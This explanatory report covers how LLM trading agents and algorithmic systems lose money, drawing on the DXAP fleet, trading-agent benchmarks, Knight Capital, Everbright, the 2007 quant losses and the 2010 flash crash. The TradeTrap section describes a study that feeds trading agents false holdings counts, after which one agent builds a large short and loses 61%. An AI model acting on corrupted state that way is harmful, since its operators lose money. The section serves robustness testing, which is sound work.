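The exchange liquidated 205 of the 6,400 positions (3.2%), but those positions accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Of the 205, 128 (62%) came from one combination of settings: a momentum strategy, which buys what has been rising, with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. About 11% of all positions used that combination, and about 18% of them were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of the rest. Seventy different agents contributed to this group, so a few broken agents can't explain the result. None of the 411 momentum positions with the slider at a lower setting were liquidated.

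The figures show that a platform could have spotted most of the danger before the first trade. But turning down the slider might not have saved an aggressive user's money, because users chose these settings themselves, and someone who asks for constant momentum trading may well ask for more risk in other ways.

Other results also suggest that leverage depends on the settings. Each step up on the risk slider added about 0.4 to an agent's leverage. When users named a leverage in their strategy text, the leverage used followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. Market conditions and recent profits had no comparable influence.

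To make the model account for risk, Barton and colleagues also tested a prompt that required it to calculate and state its distance from liquidation before opening a position. Agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened one, but still chose the same sizes. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others.

The agents weren't randomly assigned to state the distance to liquidation, so the results don't show that stating it caused liquidations. Barton and colleagues think the statement was a sign of aggressive intent. The exercise failed to help partly because the distance at leverage 5 is always about 20%, whether the asset is calm or volatile, so it looks equally safe in both cases until someone divides it by the volatility. The prompt also didn't connect the answer to any action, so an agent could report a dangerous distance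 and keep the leverage its user had asked for.

### How far the record can be trusted

Most of the DXAP accounts were simulated, trading $10,000 of pretend money at live prices. The simulation left out slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price a trader gets) and the funding payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other. Its maintenance margin also let positions run roughly twice as long before liquidation as Hyperliquid, the real exchange, would have allowed. On the real exchange, losses would probably have come sooner and been larger.

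The record also covers only crypto markets. Barton and colleagues built both platforms, so they have an interest in concluding that good trading software matters more than the choice of model. But they also report results that reflect badly on their work. The DXAP fleet lost money, and only 15% of its active accounts were ahead over a week in August, compared with 53% of a sample of human traders on Hyperliquid. That sample came from a leaderboard, so it may favour the humans. The group also retracted three of its own earlier findings.

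The biggest gap is that 86 of the 91 agents active on 22 July used the same model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, so differences among those 86 have to come from something else. The finding that settings explain leverage is reliable within this fleet, but we can't tell from it how another model would have behaved under the same settings.

The group tested Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7 by replaying 416 situations from seven days on the platform. It scored each decision by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best achievable result. Average regret was between 2.63% and 2.64% for all three models, a difference well within chance. Claude was more consistent. When the models had to make a trade and faced the same situation three times, Claude changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of cases, compared with about 90–95% for the Qwen models. This consistency brought no measurable gain,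 and running Claude cost $204, compared with $8 for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

This is decent evidence that a more expensive model wouldn't have picked better short-term trades. It is weaker evidence about sizing, because the published comparisons cover what the models chose to trade and in which direction, but don't show whether any of them cut its leverage when volatility rose. Regret may also be an insensitive measure here. If most of it comes from unpredictable price moves, a model with somewhat better judgement would score about the same.

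### Other models in other markets

Several public tests give different models the same software, unlike the DXAP record. In *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), each of six models was told current prices and its own holdings, and used tools to check prices, search the web, read news, do calculations and trade. The software rejected any order that cost more than the available cash, and the model had to try again.

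Between 1 October and 7 November 2025, the agent running MiniMax-M2 gained 9.6% on large US technology stocks, with a maximum drawdown of 4.9%, while an index fund of the same stocks gained 1.9%. GPT-5 gained 1.6%, with a maximum drawdown of 10.6%. In a two-week crypto test in which the index lost 14.3%, DeepSeek-v3.1 lost 12.2%, the least of the six agents, partly because it held up to 41% of its money in cash. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its positions through the fall and lost 18.6%.

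Fan and colleagues conclude that risk control determines which agents hold up across markets. They may be right, but five weeks is a short test. MiniMax-M2's portfolio had an annual volatility of about 25%, and at that level a swing of 8 percentage points over five weeks is ordinary. In the Chinese stock market, MiniMax-M2 had the smallest drawdown of the six models, but none of them beat the index.

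*StockBench* (2025) tested agents over four months and found that they could make money but rarely beat simple baselines, even with no trading costs. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) tested models live for 50 days and found that those that did well in one market often did badly in another. High scores on general AI benchmarks also didn't carry over to trading.

The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, in which the start-up Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade on Hyperliquid. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, the first season ended in November 2025 with Qwen3 Max at $12,231 and GPT-5 at $4,126. Together, the six lost about 30% of their money. Nof1 then ran four two-week contests in US technology stocks, one of them with high leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the eight models lost about a third of their capital overall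 and made a profit in only 6 of 32 results. It also reported that the models made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

A currency-trading test that began at the University of Hong Kong in April 2026 gave ten models $100,000 each, with the same tools and leverage settings. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports that results after six weeks ranged from a gain of 9.9% to a loss of 15.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 used relatively high leverage and had larger drawdowns. Kimi K2.5 took less risk and was among the top earners, and GPT-5.4 kept its exposure low throughout. The models used different amounts of leverage under identical settings, so the choice of model clearly made a difference, but with only one account per model, some of that difference could be chance.

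*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), the most careful recent test, replayed three periods in the US stock market (the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and most of 2026) and showed the agent each headline only after its publication time. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, completed 91 runs. None had a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so rankings based on a single run are unreliable.

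These agents were cautious at the wrong times. At the market's peak in February 2020, they had 69% of their money in stocks on average. At the low in March they had 14%, and by the end of June, after most of the rebound, only 42%. In a separate set of 54 runs, Wang offered three models a margin account that let them hold positions worth up to twice their own money. None borrowed, and their positions averaged only 47% of their money.

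Wang's agents used no leverage when it was merely available, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models naturally take too much. The DXAP agents used leverage of 5, but they traded on a platform built for leveraged trading, and users often asked for it. The markets and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. None of these tests used the strongest models available in December 2026, which might do better.

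### Agents that contained their losses

Some agents have kept their losses under control. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,627 closed positions from four agents that traded mostly crypto between February and August 2026. The language model chose the asset, the direction, a profit target and a stop (the price at which to close a losing position). Separate software closed the positions.

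In those trades, 97.5% of the adverse price movement stayed within the stops set at the start. No agent widened its stops after a loss, and none started trading more often, a habit human traders are notorious for. The record covers a 29% fall in Bitcoin's price and the recovery that followed.

Each agent was supposed to hold at most five positions at once, but one held as many as seven and stayed over the limit for 28 days. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration setting switched off the software that executed the stops. Hygentra, which runs the agents, wrote the study, and 82% of the positions were simulated. Position size was missing from about 89% of the records, so it's impossible to tell how much of an account each trade put at risk.

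Three of the four agents used the same typical stop in calm and volatile markets, so they didn't adjust to volatility much more than the DXAP agents did. But their software closed losing positions at about 1% (4–5% for the agent that held positions longest), long before a liquidation could happen. Even so, the busiest agent lost money on average, and would have even if every stop had worked perfectly.

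Barton and colleagues got a similar result when they compared their agents' actual exits with a fixed rule that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result by 0.39% per position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines language-model analysts with fixed rules for building the portfolio and placing orders. Its simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for an S&P 500 fund, but had a larger maximum drawdown. The account was running on the system's rule-based fallbacks, so the gain is weak evidence about the language models. In replays, holding a constant share of cash produced about the same return as letting the models' view of the market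 set that share.

### Instructions compared with enforced settings

Wang reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's exposure to stocks by adding one rule to its prompt, which told it to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when the market was uncertain or unfavourable. The share it held in stocks fell in all six paired comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and the maximum drawdown shrank by 9.4 points. The rule had no measurable effect on returns. After the liquidation-distance prompt failed, Barton and colleagues concluded that no amount of arithmetic in a prompt can fix a danger that comes from a setting. Wang's results show that this is too strong as a general claim about prompts.

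Wang's rule specified an amount and a condition. The software had already assessed the condition and labelled the market in each prompt as favourable, neutral, uncertain or unfavourable, so the model only had to follow the instruction. The DXAP prompt instead required a number and left the model to decide what to do about it. The DXAP agents were good at following explicit numbers, with a 0.84 correlation between requested and actual leverage, so a prompt that said "use leverage of at most 1 when hourly volatility is above 1.5%" might have worked quite well.

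A rule that a model usually follows is different from a limit it can't exceed. On DX Terminal Pro, the activity slider restrained agents even when the user's strategy text demanded more trading. On DXAP, strategy text routinely overrode the same kind of slider. A user who switched from DX Terminal Pro to DXAP would have had no way of knowing that the slider no longer reliably limited trading. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *OpenPM* that published results for trading agents can look better than they should when a risk limit is described but not enforced. Their test system translates written limits into constraints and applies them to the portfolio the agent actually holds.

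### Weak judgement or poor design

Both explanations have some support, but for different mistakes. Selling near the bottom in 2020 looks like weak judgement, because no user was pushing Wang's agents to sell, and a simple trend-following rule with the same trading costs made 67% that year, more than any of the agents. The differences in leverage between models in the Hong Kong test also suggest that the model is the cause.

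Poor design seems the better explanation for the constant leverage of 5. Users could request a leverage without reference to volatility, the agents largely followed their instructions, and the software had no check to prevent this. The clearest causal result from DXAP also concerns design. The platform displayed the three assets that had risen most, and agents picked the third about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market position but wasn't displayed. If leaving one line out of a prompt can change what an agent buys, leaving out a link between volatility and leverage could plausibly change how much it risks.

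The effects of the model and its settings are hard to separate completely. A skilled human trader told to use leverage of 5 on a very volatile coin would probably question the instruction, and a better model might too. Testing this would require keeping the settings fixed, changing the model and comparing the leverage chosen at each level of volatility, with enough repeated runs to rule out luck.

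A platform can already scale leverage to volatility with one line of code. Barton and colleagues recommend building this into the trading tool itself and having the tool open each position and place its stop in a single step. In one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

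## When a firm loses count of its own orders: Knight Capital in 2012

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a firm that traded US shares on behalf of retail brokers, sent millions of orders that nobody had asked for and lost more than $460 million. The loss happened because a program lost count of the shares it had already traded, not because of a wrong forecast or an oversized bet. The missing confirmation for 800 shares in the example at the start is the same kind of error.

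The most detailed account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC wrote the order to show that Knight had broken a rule, so it focuses on what the firm lacked.

### A reused flag and a missed server

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split incoming "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders. The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

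Orders for the programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code SMARS ran. Knight reused a flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. It had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Knight planned to replace that code with the new code.

Power Peg also had a hidden defect. It had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code and didn't retest Power Peg. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing ran Power Peg.

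Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it.

Each of these mistakes would have been harmless without the others. If Knight had chosen a new flag, the eighth server would probably have just mishandled the new orders. If the counter had still worked, Power Peg would have filled each order once and stopped.

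### From 212 orders to 4 million trades

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the flag started Power Peg on the eighth. Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and SMARS sent child orders for 100 shares each. A working counter would have stopped it after ten trades, but Power Peg didn't have one, so SMARS kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but didn't pass this information to SMARS.

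In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades for each parent order and nearly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would probably have caught very few of them.

Together, the trades were large enough to move prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and the price moved by more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

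### A small net position and a large loss

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its gross position was therefore about $6.65 billion and its net position about $0.35 billion, which was less than the eventual loss.

As in the earlier two-share example, a net figure is a poor guide when the prices of the bought and shorted shares move apart, and Knight's own orders had pushed them apart. Popper (2012) reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that the trades had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and that the losses appeared to come from selling the overpriced shares back at lower prices. With a short position, the reverse happens. Heavy selling pushes the price down, and the firm then has to buy the shares back for more than it received.

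The table shows what a 7% price move would do to Knight's final position in each case.

| Price move | Shares bought ($3.5bn) | Shares sold short ($3.15bn) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 154 stocks fall 7% | −$245m | +$221m | −$25m |
| Bought shares fall 7%, shorted shares rise 7% | −$245m | −$221m | −$466m |

The second row is close to what Knight lost. The actual loss was about 6.9% of the gross position.

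Knight's final net position was well below $500 million, so a limit set at that amount would have allowed it. The net position may have been higher at some point during the 45 minutes, but the SEC gives only the final totals.

The portfolio formula from earlier would have been misleading too. Suppose the 154 positions were equal in size, the market had a daily volatility of 1%, and each stock's independent moves had a volatility of 2%. The combined standard deviation would be about $11 million and the one-day VaR at 97.5% about $22 million. Knight lost roughly 20 times that. The volatilities are invented, but any estimate based on normal days would have the same problem, because Knight was making more than half of the trades in 37 stocks, which it did not do on normal days.

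### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight did have a gross position limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders, so SMARS kept sending them. At the morning's average pace, the position would have passed $2 million in about a second. The final position was more than 3,000 times the limit.

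Its other limits had gaps as well:

- Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that were still waiting to trade.
- Knight had no limit for the whole firm that would automatically block new orders.
- A price check capped how far an order could stray from the best available price, at 9.5%. It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and the 212 orders were of that kind.

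One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but the firm had no similar stop on the router.

Senior staff also saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions but not their limits, so users had to know the limits already. It sent no automatic alerts, and in heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where this one was coming from.

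From about 8:01 that morning, orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the fault.

### A repair that made things worse

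Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. Its technology staff looked for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market and kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

This was a reasonable guess, since the new code was the most obvious recent change. But incoming orders still carried the reused flag. Without the new code, that flag started Power Peg on the other seven servers too, so the fault was now on all eight.

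Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause was. It would also have interrupted genuine customer business, because SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US shares. That is a hard decision for a technician to make alone, and the SEC criticised Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading, so almost any interruption to normal business would have been cheaper.

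The SEC also pointed out that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, though it is easier to see afterwards which check was missing. Knight also had no check comparing the orders entering SMARS with the orders leaving it. That would have been more useful, because it would have caught this fault within seconds and doesn't depend on anyone predicting what will go wrong.

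Knight had a warning in October 2011, when its market-making desk accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote prices on Monday morning and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. When compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls, they mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, so they could easily fail to notice that one was missing.

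### What it cost

Knight first put the loss at $440 million, more than its revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter. It later reported a pre-tax loss of $461.1 million from the incident, including related costs. According to Popper, its shares fell 32% on the day of the incident and 63% the next day. Knight raised $400 million on 6 August by issuing new preferred shares, and in July 2013 its parent company combined with a rival, GETCO.

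The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connection to the market. The fine was under 3% of the trading loss. Knight had also broken short-selling rules, because its router sold shares without marking the orders as short sales or first arranging to borrow the shares. A single software fault had led to market, liquidity and conduct losses at once.

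### Everbright Securities in 2013

On 16 August 2013, a similar failure at Everbright Securities, a Chinese brokerage, took about two seconds. A trader there was buying the shares that make up an exchange-traded fund, hoping to profit from a gap between their price and the fund's. The trader had a limit of 80 million yuan for the day. Everbright's own report, reproduced in Zhang Qiang's *内部控制与风险管理缺陷及其防控对策*, a teaching case from Northwest Normal University, describes the failure.

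At 11:02 the trader sent a set of orders worth no more than 2 million yuan. Just after 11:05, a fault in the order-generating software produced 26,082 unintended orders within two seconds. A second program should have checked them against the available money, but the check failed for market orders, which accept whatever price is on offer. Beijing Review (2013) reported that the orders totaled 23.4 billion yuan, nearly 300 times the trader's limit, and that 7.27 billion yuan of them went through. It also quoted Everbright's president, who said the system had repeated an order after not receiving the usual feedback.

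The Shanghai Composite index was up 5.96% within about two minutes. In its *SSE Q&A on "Incident of Everbright Securities" on August 16*, the Shanghai Stock Exchange said it had accepted the orders because each complied with its rules on price and size. Exchange staff identified the account at 11:06 and telephoned the firm at 11:07. According to Everbright, the trader noticed the abnormal total at about the same time, cancelled the remaining orders and shut the program down.

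That reaction was quick but still far too slow. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to shut the system down, whereas at Everbright only an automatic check could have stopped the orders in time. According to *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013), the Chinese regulator found that the firm had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days and had tested it too little. The department that ran it had never been part of the firm's internal risk controls.

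Everbright's position was also easier to see than Knight's because it had only bought shares, so its net and gross positions were equal. Chinese rules didn't allow it to sell the shares the same day, so it sold stock-index futures to offset the risk. It put its initial loss at 194 million yuan.

Everbright's response then caused a bigger problem than the fault. Its internal rules required it to hedge after a system failure, and the trader began doing so before midday. But the firm kept hedging in the afternoon before telling the public what had happened, and the regulator ruled that this was insider trading. The regulator fined the firm 523.3 million yuan, about 2.7 times the reported loss, and banned four executives from the industry for life, according to Shanghai Daily's *Everbright slapped with record fine*. A written procedure is therefore not enough if it covers only financial risk.

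### The same errors around a language model

SMARS was fixed-rule software, so Knight's loss isn't evidence that AI models make bad trading decisions. We also can't use it to estimate how often routers fail, because routers that work don't get detailed public reports.

But a model's orders pass through similar software, and a more capable model doesn't fix a broken share counter in that software. Of the 26 language-model options-trading systems that *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined, 17 can place orders without a person approving each one.

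In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave trading agents a false count of their holdings. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large US stocks in a replay of one October's prices. The record of trades stayed correct, but the agents couldn't see it.

One agent always saw its holding of one stock as zero, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.8% to 9.8% because it had put more money into a rising market. A supervisor who checked only the profit would have thought the agent was doing better, but its largest holding at any point had grown from 39% of the portfolio to 63%.

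A second agent kept selling because it always read its position as a holding to reduce. The software allowed short selling, so the agent built up a short position worth several times its capital, and it lost 61% of its money. Its cash balance was misleading too, because it rose throughout as the short sales brought in cash.

The experiment covers only one month, and the false count stayed in place throughout. A stronger model might notice that its purchases never appeared in its holdings. It would be safer to have ordinary code compare the agent's count of its holdings with the broker's record before each order, because that check works with any model.

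The opposite error has happened in a live system. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a language-model trading agent that ran on a practice account at live market prices. At one point the broker's server returned a success message without an order number, and the software recorded the orders as submitted even though they did not exist. This used up five trading rules that could each fire only once until someone reset them. If one of those rules had been a stop-loss, the position would have lost its protection while the log showed a sale order. No automatic check caught the error, and the operator found it by reading the log.

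Ordinary code monitored the prices and triggered the rules, so the language model wasn't the cause. This fits Barton and colleagues' conclusion that the software around their agents shaped behaviour more than the models' reasoning did.

Trading firms normally look for such errors by comparing their records with their broker's every day. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, found no study that had tested this check on a trading agent with planted faults. A daily check can find an error like the one in AllPath, but it would have been too slow for Knight or Everbright. A system that sends 1,500 orders a second needs a comparison that runs continuously and can block the next order.

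Language models may be able to help find faulty limits before they cause losses. In AllPath, the model reviewed the trading rules each night and found one that allowed further buying only while a holding was below "12", meaning 12% of the portfolio. The rest of the system wrote percentages as fractions, so the software treated the limit as 1,200%, which could never have stopped a purchase. The model proposed a correction, and the operator approved it.

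## When many systems sell at once: August 2007 and May 2010

Knight and Everbright lost money because their software was faulty. Systems that work as designed can also cause a large loss together. This can happen through crowding, where many traders hold similar positions, so one trader's selling causes losses for the rest. It can also happen through a sudden shortage of buyers, when the traders who normally take the other side step back at the same moment. Crowding probably caused most of the damage in August 2007, and a shortage of buyers did in May 2010.

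### Losses at market-neutral funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked US shares with quantitative models suffered unprecedented losses. Most of the worst-hit funds were market-neutral: they bought and sold short roughly equal amounts, so moves in the whole market should have had little effect on them. They lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, when stock and bond markets moved relatively little. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month so far. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such move should practically never happen, so the estimated standard deviation was plainly wrong for that week.

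The funds kept their positions secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. The weight of share i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄) ÷ N

where Rᵢ is the share's return yesterday, R̄ is the average return of all the shares, and N is the number of shares. With three shares that returned +3%, 0% and −3%, the weights are −1%, 0 and +1%, so the strategy shorts the first share and buys the same amount of the third.

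This strategy makes money when yesterday's price moves reverse and loses money when they continue. Someone who sells a large portfolio over several days pushes each share's price in the same direction every day, so a run of losses is a sign of that kind of selling.

Khandani and Lo calculated the strategy's returns at two levels of leverage, measured as the gross position divided by the fund's own money. In the basic version, the fund uses $100 million of its own money to buy $100 million of shares and sell another $100 million short, so the leverage is 2. In the other version, it holds the same positions with $25 million of its own money, so the leverage is 8.

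| Day in August 2007 | Return at leverage 2 | Return at leverage 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three losses at leverage 2 add up to 6.85%. The strategy's daily standard deviation in 2006 was 0.52%, so the three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations if the days are independent. Friday's gain was 11.4 daily standard deviations. Over the whole week, the strategy lost only 0.43%, an ordinary result.

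Khandani and Lo inferred the funds' leverage, which they did not observe, from the strategy's declining profits. Its average daily return, before trading costs, fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.57% in 1998 and 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into such strategies and competition increased. To earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, a fund needed leverage of nearly 8. Real funds may have used more or less, and none could have traded thousands of shares a day without costs, so the table is a guide to that week's pattern rather than an estimate of any fund's loss.

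### From one seller to many similar portfolios

Khandani and Lo suggest that the selling began with a fund or a bank's trading desk that had lost money elsewhere, probably on loans linked to US mortgages. It needed cash or had to reduce risk quickly, so it sold what was easiest to sell, a large market-neutral portfolio of shares.

Closing such a portfolio means selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it has shorted. That pushes the first group down and the second group up, so another market-neutral fund with the same positions loses on both sides, as Knight did. At leverage 8, a 1% move in each group costs that fund 8% of its own money.

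Those losses led other funds to reduce their positions, either by choice or because they had reached their lenders' limits. Their selling caused the next round of losses on Thursday, when the S&P 500 also fell nearly 3%.

The funds could end up with similar portfolios without copying each other, because they searched the same historical data and found many of the same patterns. Many also used risk software from the same few suppliers, which gave them similar exposures. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused extreme losses at Long-Term Capital Management and other bond-trading funds, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress. Khandani and Lo think this was because such strategies had less money and less leverage behind them then, and fewer firms traded both bonds and shares this way.

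The evidence is indirect, as Khandani and Lo stress, but several details fit. World stock indices rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so ordinary funds that own shares were probably not the ones selling. The strategy lost most among medium-sized companies, where funds of this kind had the most reason to trade. The sharp recovery on Friday suggests that the selling had pushed prices away from their normal levels for a few days. That recovery would be hard to explain if the strategy had simply stopped working.

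Khandani and Lo (2011) revised their timeline in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, finding that the trouble began in July and continued until the end of the year. They dated one burst of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and another to Monday 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. Judging by its total for the week, the 2007 strategy made about 0.5% that Monday at a leverage of 2, so its daily returns did not show the selling.

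The later work also found a shortage of buyers. A simulated market-making strategy was profitable before and after the week of 6 August but lost money during it. Khandani and Lo concluded that market makers suddenly began withdrawing money on 8 August, just as other funds were trying to sell.

### Managers who cut their positions

Many managers responded to the losses by overriding their models and reducing their positions. The table shows the week's results for different choices, calculated from the simulated returns at leverage 8. The results include a gain of about 2% on Monday and leave out trading costs. They assume that the fund otherwise kept the same dollar amount in the market each day.

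| Manager's choice | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept all positions | −1.7% |
| Halved them before Thursday | −7.8% |
| Halved them before Friday | −13.6% |
| Closed them all before Thursday | −14.0% |
| Closed them all before Friday | −25.4% |

Even a manager who closed every position before Thursday, and so avoided the worst day, did much worse than one who did nothing. Khandani and Lo call the risk-cutting "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

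Managers had good reasons to override their models and sell. By Thursday evening, a fund that had kept all its positions had lost a quarter of its money, and its leverage had risen from 8 to 10.7, which many lenders would not have allowed. Nobody could be sure that prices would recover the next day, and another loss like Thursday's would have left the fund with 63% of its original money and leverage of nearly 13. Managers also couldn't easily tell a temporary forced sale from a real failure of the model, because both would look like three days of large losses. But each manager who sold put more pressure on the others to sell.

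### A sale of 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss within the next 15 minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, and the SEC published the official account of this "flash crash" in their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash*.

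Prices were already volatile that afternoon, partly because of bad economic news from Europe, and there were fewer buy orders than usual. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large fund manager, later identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against a further fall. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index.

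The manager left the selling to an execution algorithm whose one rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long it took. If 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would aim to sell 9,000 in the next.

The rule makes the algorithm sell less when the market is quiet, but volume is a poor measure of liquidity. When a fast trader buys a contract and resells it a moment later, both trades count as volume, even though nobody has agreed to hold the contract for long. Suppose each contract the algorithm sold changed hands ten more times. Each sale would then add 11 contracts to the volume, and 9% of 11 is about one, so the algorithm would sell another contract a minute later even if nobody else wanted to trade.

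By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the E-mini market, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the algorithm could have filled them all in about 24 seconds.

### High-frequency traders

High-frequency traders trade very often and usually hold positions only briefly. Kirilenko and colleagues examined their part in the crash using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account behind each one. They identified intermediaries, which were accounts that never built up large positions and whose holdings kept returning to their usual level. They called the most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers.

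Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund manager wanted to sell 75,000. The groups bought as prices fell, but they could hold so few contracts that most of the 75,000 had to be sold to others, who would buy only at much lower prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues also compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. High Frequency Traders tended to buy in seconds when prices rose and sell in seconds when they fell, and this pattern was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Market Makers normally traded against the price movement, but their pattern changed during the crash.

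In an earlier version of the paper, *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) were more critical, concluding that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse by how they responded to the selling. The two conclusions are compatible. A program that keeps its holdings small and trades with the price may do little harm on a normal day, but the same program can, without malfunctioning or changing its behaviour, deepen a fall when one seller has 75,000 contracts to sell.

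### The five-second pause and the recovery

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when stop orders, which trade automatically at a set price, would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and the E-mini began to recover. By 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

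CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports this, but the data feed for SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, also changed at almost the same moment. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to mark those trades as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away until they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and note that the delay may have been only a symptom of the heavy trading.

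The pause didn't apply to individual shares, and some kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many small investors had left stop orders, which now became orders to sell when there were very few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had traded at about $40, sold for one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

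### The dispute over the cause

CME Group disagreed with blaming the fund manager's sale. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the algorithm accounted for less than 5% of the contracts sold during the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. CME Group had an interest in defending both its market and its customer, but its figures are useful.

The 5% figure may understate the algorithm's effect, because much of the other 95% may have come from intermediaries passing contracts to one another. The algorithm's sales are better compared with the 6,000 contracts that those intermediaries were willing to hold. Its share may also have been low because its rule used the previous minute's volume. If volume nearly doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the earlier minute's volume is only about 5% of the later minute's.

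CME Group's strongest point is that the algorithm sold more contracts while prices were recovering (about 40,000) than while they were falling (about 35,000). The size of the sale therefore can't fully explain the fall, and the number of willing buyers must have mattered at least as much.

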